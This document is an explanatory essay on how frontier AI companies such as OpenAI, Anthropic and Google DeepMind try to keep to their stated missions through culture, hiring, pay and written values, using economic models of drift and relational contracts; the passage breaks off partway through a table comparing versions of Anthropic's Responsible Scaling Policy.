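# How AI Startups Use Culture and Other Informal Means to Keep to Their Mission

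## What a mission is, how companies lose it, and what can protect it

Several companies that train the most capable AI models say they exist for a public purpose, such as making advanced AI safe, and that profit is a means to it. They have to keep to that purpose while they raise money from investors, hire thousands of people and compete with one another. Law is part of what keeps them to it, but much of the rest is informal: what a company writes about its values, whom it hires, how its founders behave, how it pays people and what happens to an employee who objects.

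A company's mission is the public purpose it says it exists to serve, apart from profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. In it, the company describes its mission as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". Mission preservation means keeping a company's important decisions in line with its mission over time.

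Mission drift is the gradual movement of those decisions away from the purpose, usually towards revenue or growth. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, described to TIME in 2024 the kind of choice through which it could happen. A company earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, while its safety researchers grow more confident the longer they test before launch. Suppose the company trims the testing by a few days for one launch. Very little has changed. If it does the same at every launch, it is no longer serving the purpose it publishes, though nobody ever decided to abandon it. When Jan Leike, a safety leader at the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is an accusation of mission drift. (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the criticism and said the company had more to do.)

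Culture is the shared beliefs and habits that people in a company use to judge what is expected of them when no rule or order applies. For example, an engineer might notice an odd test result that no procedure covers on the evening before a launch. Whether she mentions it, and whether her manager is pleased or annoyed, depends on the culture.

An informal safeguard is a protection of the mission that no court would enforce, such as a norm, a hiring practice or a reputation. For example, Google displayed its old motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the motto had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). A legal safeguard is a protection written into a charter, contract, share class, trust or statute that someone can enforce. For example,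 OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has the power to appoint every director of the operating company and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A written promise, even one in a securities filing like Google's, is a legal safeguard only if someone has the right to enforce it in court.

### Three companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its certificate of incorporation described technology that would "benefit the public" and be open-sourced "when applicable". OpenAI later rephrased its mission, which became to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" (*Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, and capped what investors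 could earn. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit, and replaced investors' capped shares with ordinary ones. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%. OpenAI is still private, but its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for a stock-market listing in 2027, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

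Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding. It has since added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of its board, and a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. The company had more than 5,000 employees by the time it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and it ended its first day of trading with a market value of about $1.76 trillion.

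DeepMind, which is older than either, started in London in 2010 as a private company. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Google DeepMind describes its work as building "the next generation of AI systems safely and responsibly". It is a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, a conventional listed company with no public benefit purpose in its legal form, so any protection for DeepMind's mission has to work within that structure.

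### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) describe a form of mission drift they call "amoral drift", the tendency of listed companies to shed social commitments. They explain how this can happen even when most shareholders would rather keep those commitments.

Their model is a company with two options. In their numerical example the clean option earns $100 and harms nobody, while the dirty one earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution. Society is better off with clean, by $100 to $90, but the owners make more money from dirty. Each shareholder gives the damage some weight λ, between 0 (she cares only about money) and 1 (she counts harm to others in full), and she does so only if she feels responsible for the decision. In a vote she imagines that hers is the deciding one, so she feels responsible, and she picks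 clean if

100 > 150 − 60λ

which holds when λ is above 5/6.

Now suppose every shareholder passes that test, and a bidder arrives who cares only about money. The market expects the company to stay clean and values it at $100, but it would be worth $150 dirty. The bidder could offer, say, $120, and announce that once he has a majority he will force out the remaining holders at $110. A small shareholder knows her decision will almost certainly not change the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for the pollution that would follow. If the bid succeeds, she gets $120 by selling instead of $110. If it fails, she can buy her shares back for $100. She sells, the others reason the same way, and the bidder turns the company dirty and makes $30. A board that expects such a bid has a motive to go dirty first. Nobody makes the opposite bid, because a buyer who wanted to clean up a dirty company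 would pay at least $150 for a company that would then be worth $100.

Hart and Zingales conceded that this sort of takeover was already "a thing of the past" in the United States. Delaware's courts had made two-price offers very difficult, and the takeover defences known as poison pills in effect force a bidder to win a vote, which restores the sense of responsibility. They thought some drift might remain because directors believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's opinion, that they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value. That drift would come from what directors assume is expected of them, so it is closer to culture than to law.

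The theory concerns companies with many scattered shareholders, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not have while both were private. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adapts the theory so that the threat comes instead from "superstakeholders", who are employees and suppliers that own a stake in future profits and that the company cannot do without. A discontented shareholder can sue or sell, but a research team can walk out and a cloud provider can cut off the servers. On this account, the two companies had built defences against shareholders but left the more dangerous groups unchecked.

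The main evidence comes from five days in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back under pressure from staff and Microsoft. The chapter's account of what happened inside the company is admittedly speculative, and one case cannot establish a general tendency. But the mechanism is plausible, and it does not depend on a stock-market listing. Anthropic now has public shareholders as well, though a hostile bidder of the kind in the original model could not win control against founders with 50.1% of the vote.

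### Why AI startups are exposed

Money is the most obvious reason. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion, far more than it could hope to get from donors, and that figure now looks small. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. He adds that it had spent very little of what it raised and took in more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026, so it is hardly desperate for money. But commitments that large require revenue to keep growing for years, which makes it harder to take decisions that would slow that growth.

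The companies also depend on a small number of researchers who could quickly find another job. A young company rarely has the cash to pay them their market rate, so it pays them partly in shares. A sale of employees' stock in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Employees whose shares have nearly tripled in value on paper have a reason to dislike anything that might lower the price. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, argues in a post for ECGI, a corporate-governance institute, that reallocating formal control does little about this, because whoever supplies the money, talent or computing power has informal control whatever the charter provides. Weiss treats that influence as a danger because he has profit-driven parties in mind, but it would presumably help protect the mission if the staff cared more about the mission than about their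 shares.

Competition can also push a company away from its mission. Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI "could be fleeting", partly because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. Hart and Zingales had already described the dilemma that competition creates. If a clean company competes with a dirty one that has lower costs, it may lose the whole market, and the rival does the damage anyway. If it goes dirty, it may do less damage than the rival would have done, and make money too. They left open whether that would be acceptable.

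For an AI company, the argument that commercial success serves the mission is close to being the business plan. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that Anthropic's "overwhelming priority" is to keep up at the frontier, because it believes that good safety research requires world-leading models of its own. Anyone who accepts that premise can defend almost any commercial step as serving the mission. Some of those defences will be correct, so even honest people inside the company will find it hard to identify drift.

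A company can miss its mission for a long time without any figure going down, because benefit to humanity can't be counted every quarter the way profit can. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises the same difficulty when it considers paying staff in shares that depend on safety results. Whoever measures those results gains great influence over pay, and some harms may surface only years after staff have received the shares.

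### What law offers, and what it leaves open

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than the shareholders' financial interests. It can sell shares and list on an exchange, as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade have done. In a conventional company in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors may consider workers, customers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter.

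Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. From 2020 it no longer required a supermajority shareholder vote for a company to become a PBC or stop being one (Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*, 2026). The status is now easier to acquire and to give up.

The PBC form protects directors in one respect, by giving them more room to refuse a high offer for the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how little room a conventional board has. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. On 29 July 2026 a Delaware court ruled for the first time on the duties of PBC directors. It held that a conventional board's special duties to seek the best price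 in a sale of control do not apply to a PBC (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

The law does much less to make directors serve the mission. Israel told TIME that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate." Shareholders would find it harder to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit, he said, but he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who did the opposite. Hart and Zingales doubted in 2017 that mission statements in charters would bind anyone, since courts are reluctant to second-guess business decisions even when the goal is as clear as profit. The law, then, mostly lets directors serve the mission if they want to. Whether they do depends on their own motives and on what their staff will accept.

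Companies use several informal means to keep to their mission, and they tend to adopt them in a certain order. Founders usually begin by writing down the mission and the stated values, which are the principles the company publishes about itself. Next they hire, and may look for mission-motivated employees, who would make a personal sacrifice, such as taking lower pay, for the mission to succeed. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the community already worried about AI safety. Some companies test for this motivation in a culture interview, which examines a candidate's values and commitment, while other interviews cover technical skill.

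As the staff grows, newcomers learn what the company really rewards by watching the founders, especially when a decision costs money. Pay becomes a separate issue once the shares are worth something. That issue includes what people promise to do with their wealth, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of theirs. Dissent tends to come last, when the company is large enough for employees to disagree with its leaders about what the mission requires. The company then has to decide how employees can object, whether they may refuse particular work, and what they can say if they leave.

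## What culture can and cannot enforce

Companies need most of these informal means because nobody can write a contract that spells out what "safe" or "beneficial" requires. When Anthropic's founders set up the company in 2021, they could have listed every test a model had to pass before release, but the list would have covered only the situations they could think of. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts how ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a race to develop and sell AI. The founders would probably not have thought to specify in 2021 how long a careful company should hold back a finished model when a less careful rival is about to launch one.

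### Where contracts run out

The economist David Kreps sorts the gaps in contracts into two kinds in *Transaction cost economics and the firm*, a chapter of his 1990 textbook. People could foresee some events, but thinking them all through and drafting a clause for each would cost too much. Nobody can foresee the others. He also discusses facts that both sides can see but cannot prove to the standard a court requires. An engineer may know that her team rushed a safety evaluation but find it much harder to convince a judge that the evaluation was not "responsible".

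The usual remedy is to write down who decides instead of what they must decide. Kreps's example is a graduate student, whose "contract" with her university is little more than a handbook of requirements, which the university can change, and a right to appeal to the department's chair and then the dean. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when they gave their boards unusually wide discretion. Kreps attributes the student's trust in the dean to a mixture of goodwill and the university's concern for its reputation with future students, neither of which a court enforces.

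*Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm* uses roughly this distinction to separate companies from markets. Contracts govern what a company buys from its suppliers, while shared values, customs and norms govern what its employees develop together. On this view, a frontier AI company (one that trains some of the world's most capable AI models) can hold its cloud provider to a contract but has to rely on culture for much of what its own researchers do.

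### A principle that people can check

Kreps tried to explain how culture could fill the gap in another work from 1990, *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*. A company adopts a simple principle, makes sure people know it, and applies it even to cases that nobody foresaw. Employees still can't know in advance what their managers will decide, but they can predict roughly how their managers will decide it and judge afterwards whether the decision fitted the principle. For Kreps, culture is partly the principle and partly the means by which people learn it. Camerer and Vepsalainen (1988) had already described culture in much the same way in *The Economic Efficiency of Corporate Culture*, as broad rules that employees understand without anyone spelling them out. The economist Willemien Kets points out that companies often pass such rules on through stories or slogans.

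For example, a company's principle might be "if we doubt that a model is safe, we delay it". Suppose an evaluation then finds an ability that nobody has a test for. The principle doesn't determine how long to wait, but everyone can predict that the launch will be delayed, and if it isn't, everyone knows that the managers broke the principle. A principle like "we balance safety and progress" fits any decision, so nobody could catch a manager breaking it.

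A principle simple enough to check will sometimes give the wrong answer. Kreps illustrates this with auditors, whose business depends on a reputation for honesty. If auditors tailored each audit to the client, outsiders could hardly tell whether they had been diligent. So auditors follow standard procedures, even where another procedure would reveal more, and in most cases report only that the accounts are basically in order. Similarly, a company that always delays a release when in doubt about its safety will sometimes delay a harmless model. But if managers make an exception whenever they think the delay is pointless, their staff can no longer tell a sensible exception from a breach.

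Kreps thought his work was unfinished. He wrote that economists still lacked a framework for dealing with unforeseen events, which the principle is meant to address.

In *Building an Equilibrium*, Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021) tested part of the idea in a laboratory. They paired each buyer with one seller for a trading game of many rounds, with profits that depended on quality and price. The participants knew that the game would change after a few rounds, but not how. Before trading, each pair could talk and write a non-binding agreement about how to play the whole game. Some wrote a narrow rule for the game they knew. Others wrote a broad principle that would also apply to games they had not seen. Such a principle might be "choose whatever earns us most together and split it evenly". Shortly before the change, the researchers described several possible changes and asked the participants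 what their agreement required in each case and what they expected both sides to do.

The pairs with a principle earned more after the change. They were no more likely than the other pairs to agree on what their agreement required, but they were more willing to do what they thought it required. The principles may not have caused these differences, since people who cooperate well may also be people who write good principles. The researchers therefore nudged more pairs towards stating a principle. More of these pairs settled on the efficient quality immediately after the change, but some buyers paid less than the sellers expected, the pairs fell into conflict, and they performed no better in the long run.

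Gibbons and colleagues suspect that many of the nudged principles were worse than the ones pairs came up with themselves. If so, a company can't acquire Kreps's kind of culture just by publishing a principle. It also seems important that the nudged pairs agreed about quality but then disagreed about price. A company's staff might agree that a launch should wait and still fight over whose budget or bonus pays for the delay.

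### When a promise that no court enforces will hold

A relational contract is an understanding that people keep because each side values the future relationship, not because a court would enforce it. Gibbons, an economist at MIT, borrows the economist Oliver Williamson's description of such contracts as "deals that start when you sign them". Gibbons and Henderson (2012) argue that the parties have to solve two problems, clarity and credibility. Clarity is whether both sides understand the promise the same way, and Kreps's principle is meant to help with that. Credibility is whether the person who made the promise will have a reason to keep it.

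Baker, Gibbons and Murphy modelled credibility inside a company in 1999. A manager can let her subordinates make certain decisions, but she can take that power back whenever she likes, so they hold it, in their phrase, "loaned, not owned". Suppose a chief executive has told her safety team that it may delay any launch. On the eve of an important launch the team says no. If she overrules it, she gains an amount G, once. From the next year on she loses an amount L every year, because good people leave and those who stay stop reporting problems. Let d be the weight she puts on next year compared with this year. Those future losses are then worth

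dL + d²L + d³L + … = L × d/(1 − d)

to her today, and she keeps her promise if

G ≤ L × d/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9, d/(1 − d) is 9, so if the yearly loss is 10 (say, $10 million), breaking the promise costs her 90. The norm survives a temptation of 50 but not one of 200. To survive 200, it would need a yearly loss above about 22, or d above about 0.95.

A norm that has held through many small temptations may still give way without warning to a large one. An AI company's temptations tend to grow with its revenue, since a week's delay costs more when customers spend more, and a stock-market listing may add to them. The yearly loss from breaking the norm may not grow as fast.

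If the chief executive expects to leave in two years and doesn't care what happens after that, she counts only two years of losses, 9 for the first and 8.1 for the second. The total is 17.1, so she would break the norm for a temptation of 50, even though the company as a whole still stands to lose 90. She would resist a temptation of 50 only if she expected to stay for at least eight years.

Kreps's textbook describes a possible way round this, using an imaginary company called Honest A, Inc. Each owner runs it for one period and then retires. If customers trust her, she makes 1 by treating them honestly or 2 by cheating them. She pays 10 for the company and can sell it for 10 when she retires, provided that no owner has ever cheated. Money next period is worth 95% as much to her as money now. She therefore treats customers honestly even though she is about to retire. She ends up 0.5 ahead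 if she is honest (1 − 10 + 9.5) and 8 behind if she cheats (2 − 10), because nobody will then buy the company.

An executive who holds shares in an AI company is in a similar position to Honest A, which owns nothing except its reputation, but her shares are also a claim on the company's revenue. If the revenue gained by skipping a safety test outweighs the damage to the company's reputation, the shares give her a reason to skip it.

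The yearly loss L exists only because staff expect the chief executive to keep her promise, and they react when she breaks it. If they expect her to overrule the safety team whenever it is inconvenient, nobody is shocked when she does, so L is close to zero and she may as well overrule it. Both situations are stable. Kreps notes that repeated dealings can settle into many different patterns, which makes definite predictions difficult, and Kets adds that existing theories do not explain why some organisations end up with better patterns than others.

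Reputation also gives a company a stronger reason to behave well than it gives any one employee. Kreps imagines an engineer at Honda who must make all the effort of working carefully himself, while the company's reputation would barely suffer if he slacked off. A researcher deciding whether to spend her weekend rechecking a safety result has a similar incentive. Kreps thought that pressure from colleagues and supervisors solved this problem, but he did not model it and suggested that his readers try.

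### Employees who want the mission to succeed

Colleagues need to apply less pressure to a researcher who already wants the mission to succeed. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models what happens when a mission-driven employer hires such people.

In their model an employee works on a project that either succeeds or fails. Her effort e is the probability of success, and it costs her e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer. It brings the employee a bonus b and, if she believes in the mission, a satisfaction worth θ to her. She therefore chooses an effort of b + θ. The employer picks the bonus that leaves it with the most, which works out as

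b = (π − θ)/2

or no bonus at all if she cares about success more than the employer does. (This assumes that she has no very attractive offer elsewhere.)

Suppose a successful project is worth π = 0.6 to the employer. An employee who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 for success, and her project succeeds 30% of the time. An employee who also values the project's success itself, at θ = 0.2, gets a smaller bonus of 0.2, and her project succeeds 40% of the time. Before paying the fixed wage, the employer earns an average of 0.09 from the first employee and 0.16 from the second.

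Now suppose the employer finds a more lucrative mission that would raise π from 0.6 to 0.7, but the second employee does not believe in it, so her θ would fall to zero. If the employer switched, it would earn about 0.12 from her instead of 0.16. The switch would be profitable only if π rose by more than θ fell, which means above 0.8. Employees can thus protect a mission without striking, leaking or resigning, as long as the employer knows that they will work less hard for a purpose they don't share.

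This protection has several weaknesses. Besley and Ghatak use the same calculation to explain why public bureaucracies resist useful innovations. Staff attached to one approach to AI safety could just as easily resist evidence that it doesn't work.

It is also temporary. Over time, people who dislike the new mission leave, the employer recruits others who like it, and effort recovers. Besley and Ghatak quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who described recruiting people with congenial values as a strategy for changing an organisation. A fast-growing company can do this without confrontation. If its staff doubles in a year, at least half are newcomers by the end of it.

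Outside offers weaken the protection further. When other employers pay well enough, the bonus in the model equals what the market requires minus θ. A mission then lets the company pay less than the market rate, but its pay must still rise with the market. This is a serious problem for companies whose researchers could quickly find another job.

Some evidence from American hospitals is consistent with this. Besley and Ghatak cite studies in which for-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit hospitals did. As competition grew, nonprofit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic results. Other explanations would also fit these findings, and field experiments on pay and motivation come closer to a real test. The model also makes two assumptions that a company cannot. It assumes that managers can increase or damage motivation only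 by changing the mission, and that employers can see perfectly who is motivated.

### How a company comes to share beliefs, right or wrong

People who want the same thing can still disagree about how to get it. Eric Van den Steen, in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), explains how a company's staff come to agree. A manager wants people who will make the decisions she would have made, so she hires those who see the world as she does. For the same reason, applicants prefer to work with people who share their views. Employees then go through the same successes and failures and draw similar lessons. This would explain why managers influence a company's culture and how it can persist even as the people change.

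A company's staff can all share a belief whether or not it is true. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 qualified researchers believe a company must build the most capable models to do good safety research. A company founded on that belief hires 100 people, all from those 300. Its staff would agree just as firmly if the belief were false. The company then launches five models after unusually short testing, and nothing goes wrong. The whole staff becomes more confident, though they may only have been lucky.

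Kreps treats culture as a tool that solves a problem, whereas for Van den Steen it can be a by-product of things managers do for other reasons, such as hiring people they trust, so a company can end up with too much of it. *Set in Stone*, a 2026 conference paper on where corporate cultures come from, credits both economists with the argument that shared beliefs let managers delegate more and monitor less. If everyone at a company trying to keep to its mission reasons alike, a manager can safely leave a decision to someone else, but there may be nobody left who would notice that the shared reasoning has gone wrong.

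A norm can persist after people stop believing in it. In *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) use a theoretical model to show why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs and values. They find this more likely in attractive organisations, and frontier AI companies are presumably attractive because of their pay and prestige. An employee who scolds a colleague for skipping a safety review may care about the review, or may only think that everyone else does. Such enforcement could preserve a useful norm for a while after most of its believers have gone, but it could also preserve a norm against questioning the company's strategy, even if half the staff privately had doubts. An outsider who sees employees enforcing a norm therefore cannot conclude that they believe in it.

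### The conditions for culture to work

Taken together, these theories imply that culture can hold a company to its mission only if four things are true:

1. People in the company agree on the aim closely enough to recognise a breach of it.
2. Someone who cares about the aim can see the breach.
3. Those who see it can make it costly for the person responsible, and are willing to.
4. That person expects the future to matter, because she will still be there or will own something that loses value.

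Strength in one of these does not make up for the absence of another. In the example of the chief executive, the loss of 90 from breaking the promise outweighed a temptation of 50. If her staff would notice only half of all breaches, the expected loss falls to 45, and the norm fails. It also fails if they notice every breach but find out six years later than before, because a loss that starts so late is equivalent to only about 48 today. Even the most devoted staff in the industry may give a company very little protection if only a handful of managers see test results.

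The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The best supported is probably that the future has to matter. In laboratory games, the economist Pedro Dal Bó found in 2005 that people cooperate more when a game is more likely to continue. The experiment by Gibbons and colleagues supports the need for agreement about the aim, since pairs rarely did well after the change unless each side acted as the other expected. They knew of no earlier research on organisations that had measured this and linked it to performance, but their attempt to produce the better result by nudging people failed. The theories mostly assume that staff can see a breach and are willing to punish it. In all of the laboratory work, people played for small sums. The inequality helps to identify what would make a norm stronger or weaker, but nobody can use it to predict whether a particular norm will hold at a frontier AI company,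 because the values of G, L and d there are unknown.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is a useful case to check against the list. Its employees saw what the board had done within hours, they could badly damage the company by leaving, and the directors had good reason to take that threat seriously. In that sense the informal enforcement worked very well. But it is hard to tell from outside whether the employees were defending the mission, their leader or the value of their shares, and their motives probably differed. Staff with that much power will enforce whatever they agree on, which may not be the mission.

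## Writing a mission and values that can be held against the company

Staff can enforce a mission only if they agree on what it is, and founders usually try to create that agreement by writing the mission down. Most of what companies write doesn't help, because almost anyone could agree with it. If managers launch a half-tested model, an employee can't hold "we care deeply about safety" against them, because the managers can say they care deeply about safety too.

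A written value is usable if readers can tell from it what the company will give up, who decides in a doubtful case, and what a breach would look like from outside. Outsiders need to be able to recognize a breach because employees may own shares, fear for their jobs or never see the test results. For example, "we finish our safety tests before we launch, even if a rival launches first" makes clear what the company will give up, but not who has the authority to declare the tests finished. Outsiders also have no way of finding out when the tests were declared finished.

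### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

Google's founders explained "Don't be evil" in a letter that accompanied the 2004 share sale. They believed that shareholders would do better in the long run if the company did good things for the world, even if it gave up some short-term gains. This describes a kind of trade-off, but the founders didn't say what counts as evil or who would decide. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, told American public radio in 2013 that he had at first thought it "the stupidest rule ever", because there was no book about evil except perhaps the Bible. In 2018 Google removed the motto from the opening of its code of conduct but kept it in the closing line. It is hard to name a decision that this change would have required the company to make differently.

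OpenAI made a far more specific promise in the Charter it published in 2018. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

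Few companies can have promised to give up as much as OpenAI, which said it would stop competing and even gave a numerical threshold for when. But it did not say who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned, or who would estimate the rival's chances, and nobody outside the company could check either judgement. If OpenAI's leaders privately thought that a rival had a 60% chance of success, they could call the rival careless about safety, or announce that they put its chances at 40%, and no one could show that they had broken the promise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* nevertheless offers the clause as a reason to trust the company, listing it beside the cap on investors' returns among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

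Anthropic lists seven values in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. "Put the mission first" comes closest to a rule. Anthropic calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", so other goals should give way to it. But since Anthropic thinks good safety research requires leading models, both sides in an argument about a launch date could claim to be putting the mission first. Under another value, "Hold light and shade", staff should keep both the risks and the benefits of AI in mind, and it is hard to think of a decision that would breach this. "Ignite a race to the top on safety" is a little easier to check, because outsiders can compare Anthropic's precautions with those of its rivals. But Anthropic adds that "the market agrees" with its emphasis on safety, which leaves unclear what it would do if the market disagreed.

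These values probably affect everyday work more than large decisions. An engineer can act on "Do the simple thing that works" without asking anyone. Anthropic also writes that "none of us are bystanders" when it comes to the mission, which gives a junior employee some licence to object. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had broken any of the seven values last year. ABC News reported a similar complaint from experts, that Anthropic's plans as a listed company leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

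### How OpenAI's wording changed

A company can also rewrite a text that has become inconvenient. American nonprofits have to describe their mission every year in a public tax return, so OpenAI's changes are on record. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the statements from 2016 to 2024. At first OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the sentence about openness in 2018, and in 2021 it changed its aim from helping the world build the technology to building it itself. It added the word "safely" only in 2022, when the mission became to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

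Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 in November 2025, the month after the restructuring. It reduces all of this to one sentence, in which the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but the statements listed there include it only for 2022 and 2023. Every earlier statement did, however, mention safe AI in some form and include the phrase about financial return, and the 2024 statement drops both.

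OpenAI (2024) had defended the short version almost a year earlier, explaining that it had rephrased the mission in 2019 and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The sentence had already appeared in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI was bringing its tax return into line with what it had told the public for years. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks it suddenly abandoned safety in 2025.

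In *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, notes that safety was deleted from the mission. He argues that the boards of the foundation and the company will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The terms of the restructuring require the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not money, when they decide about safety and security. But a director who turns to the mission for guidance will find only that AGI should benefit everyone, and she could argue that launching a popular product early does that too.

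The phrase about financial return is easier to justify removing. OpenAI had taken billions of dollars from investors who expected a profit, so it was no longer "unconstrained" in any ordinary sense, and a company should not keep a false statement in its tax filing. The correction also removed words that critics would have quoted.

The promise to assist a rival faded more quietly. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not mention the promise, though he expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but Altman never said so, and the Charter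 was still on the company's website in June 2026. That month OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning Altman's. If a rival ever met the Charter's condition for assistance, staff could cite the Charter while managers cited the principles.

Altman promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", yet he gave no reason for leaving the clause out. He said only that OpenAI has to update its positions as it learns, and gave the example of its early worry about releasing the GPT-2 model, which he now considers misplaced. He could have argued more specifically that when several companies are close together at the frontier, helping one of them would not end the race. Staff and outsiders could have tested that argument.

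### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after staff protests over a military contract called Project Maven. The principles were much easier to check than the motto because they listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google added that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. This exception made the pledge clearer by showing roughly which military work Google ruled out.

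Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition over AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In place of the list, Google promised appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch replied that the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

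The argument about democracies is a serious reason for working with their armed forces. It is a much weaker explanation for why Google also dropped its separate pledge on surveillance, though the reference to human rights may cover some of what that pledge did. The new principles also make it much harder for an outsider to show a breach. A contract to build a weapon would clearly have breached the 2018 list, but now a critic would first have to show that the oversight was inappropriate.

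### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has gone further than either company in writing down what it would do under specified conditions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able, for instance, to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still begins by describing the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

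When rules are this specific, people can tell when a company breaks them. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits several breaches during the first year. For example, it completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. A company that had promised only to care about safety would have had no such breaches to report.

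Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. That may well be right, but Anthropic loosened the rule soon after it began to constrain the company. It did the same in May 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 standard, the stricter set of protections for more capable models, so that the standard no longer required it to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It put ASL-3 into effect the same month. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using one.

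On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold that would have triggered a further duty. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published version 3 of the policy, which has a higher threshold. (It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the new model. The policy did not require one, but Anthropic had promised it when it launched an earlier model.)

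Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, compared version 3 with what went before. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | No general commitment; it promises to delay very capable models only if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures |
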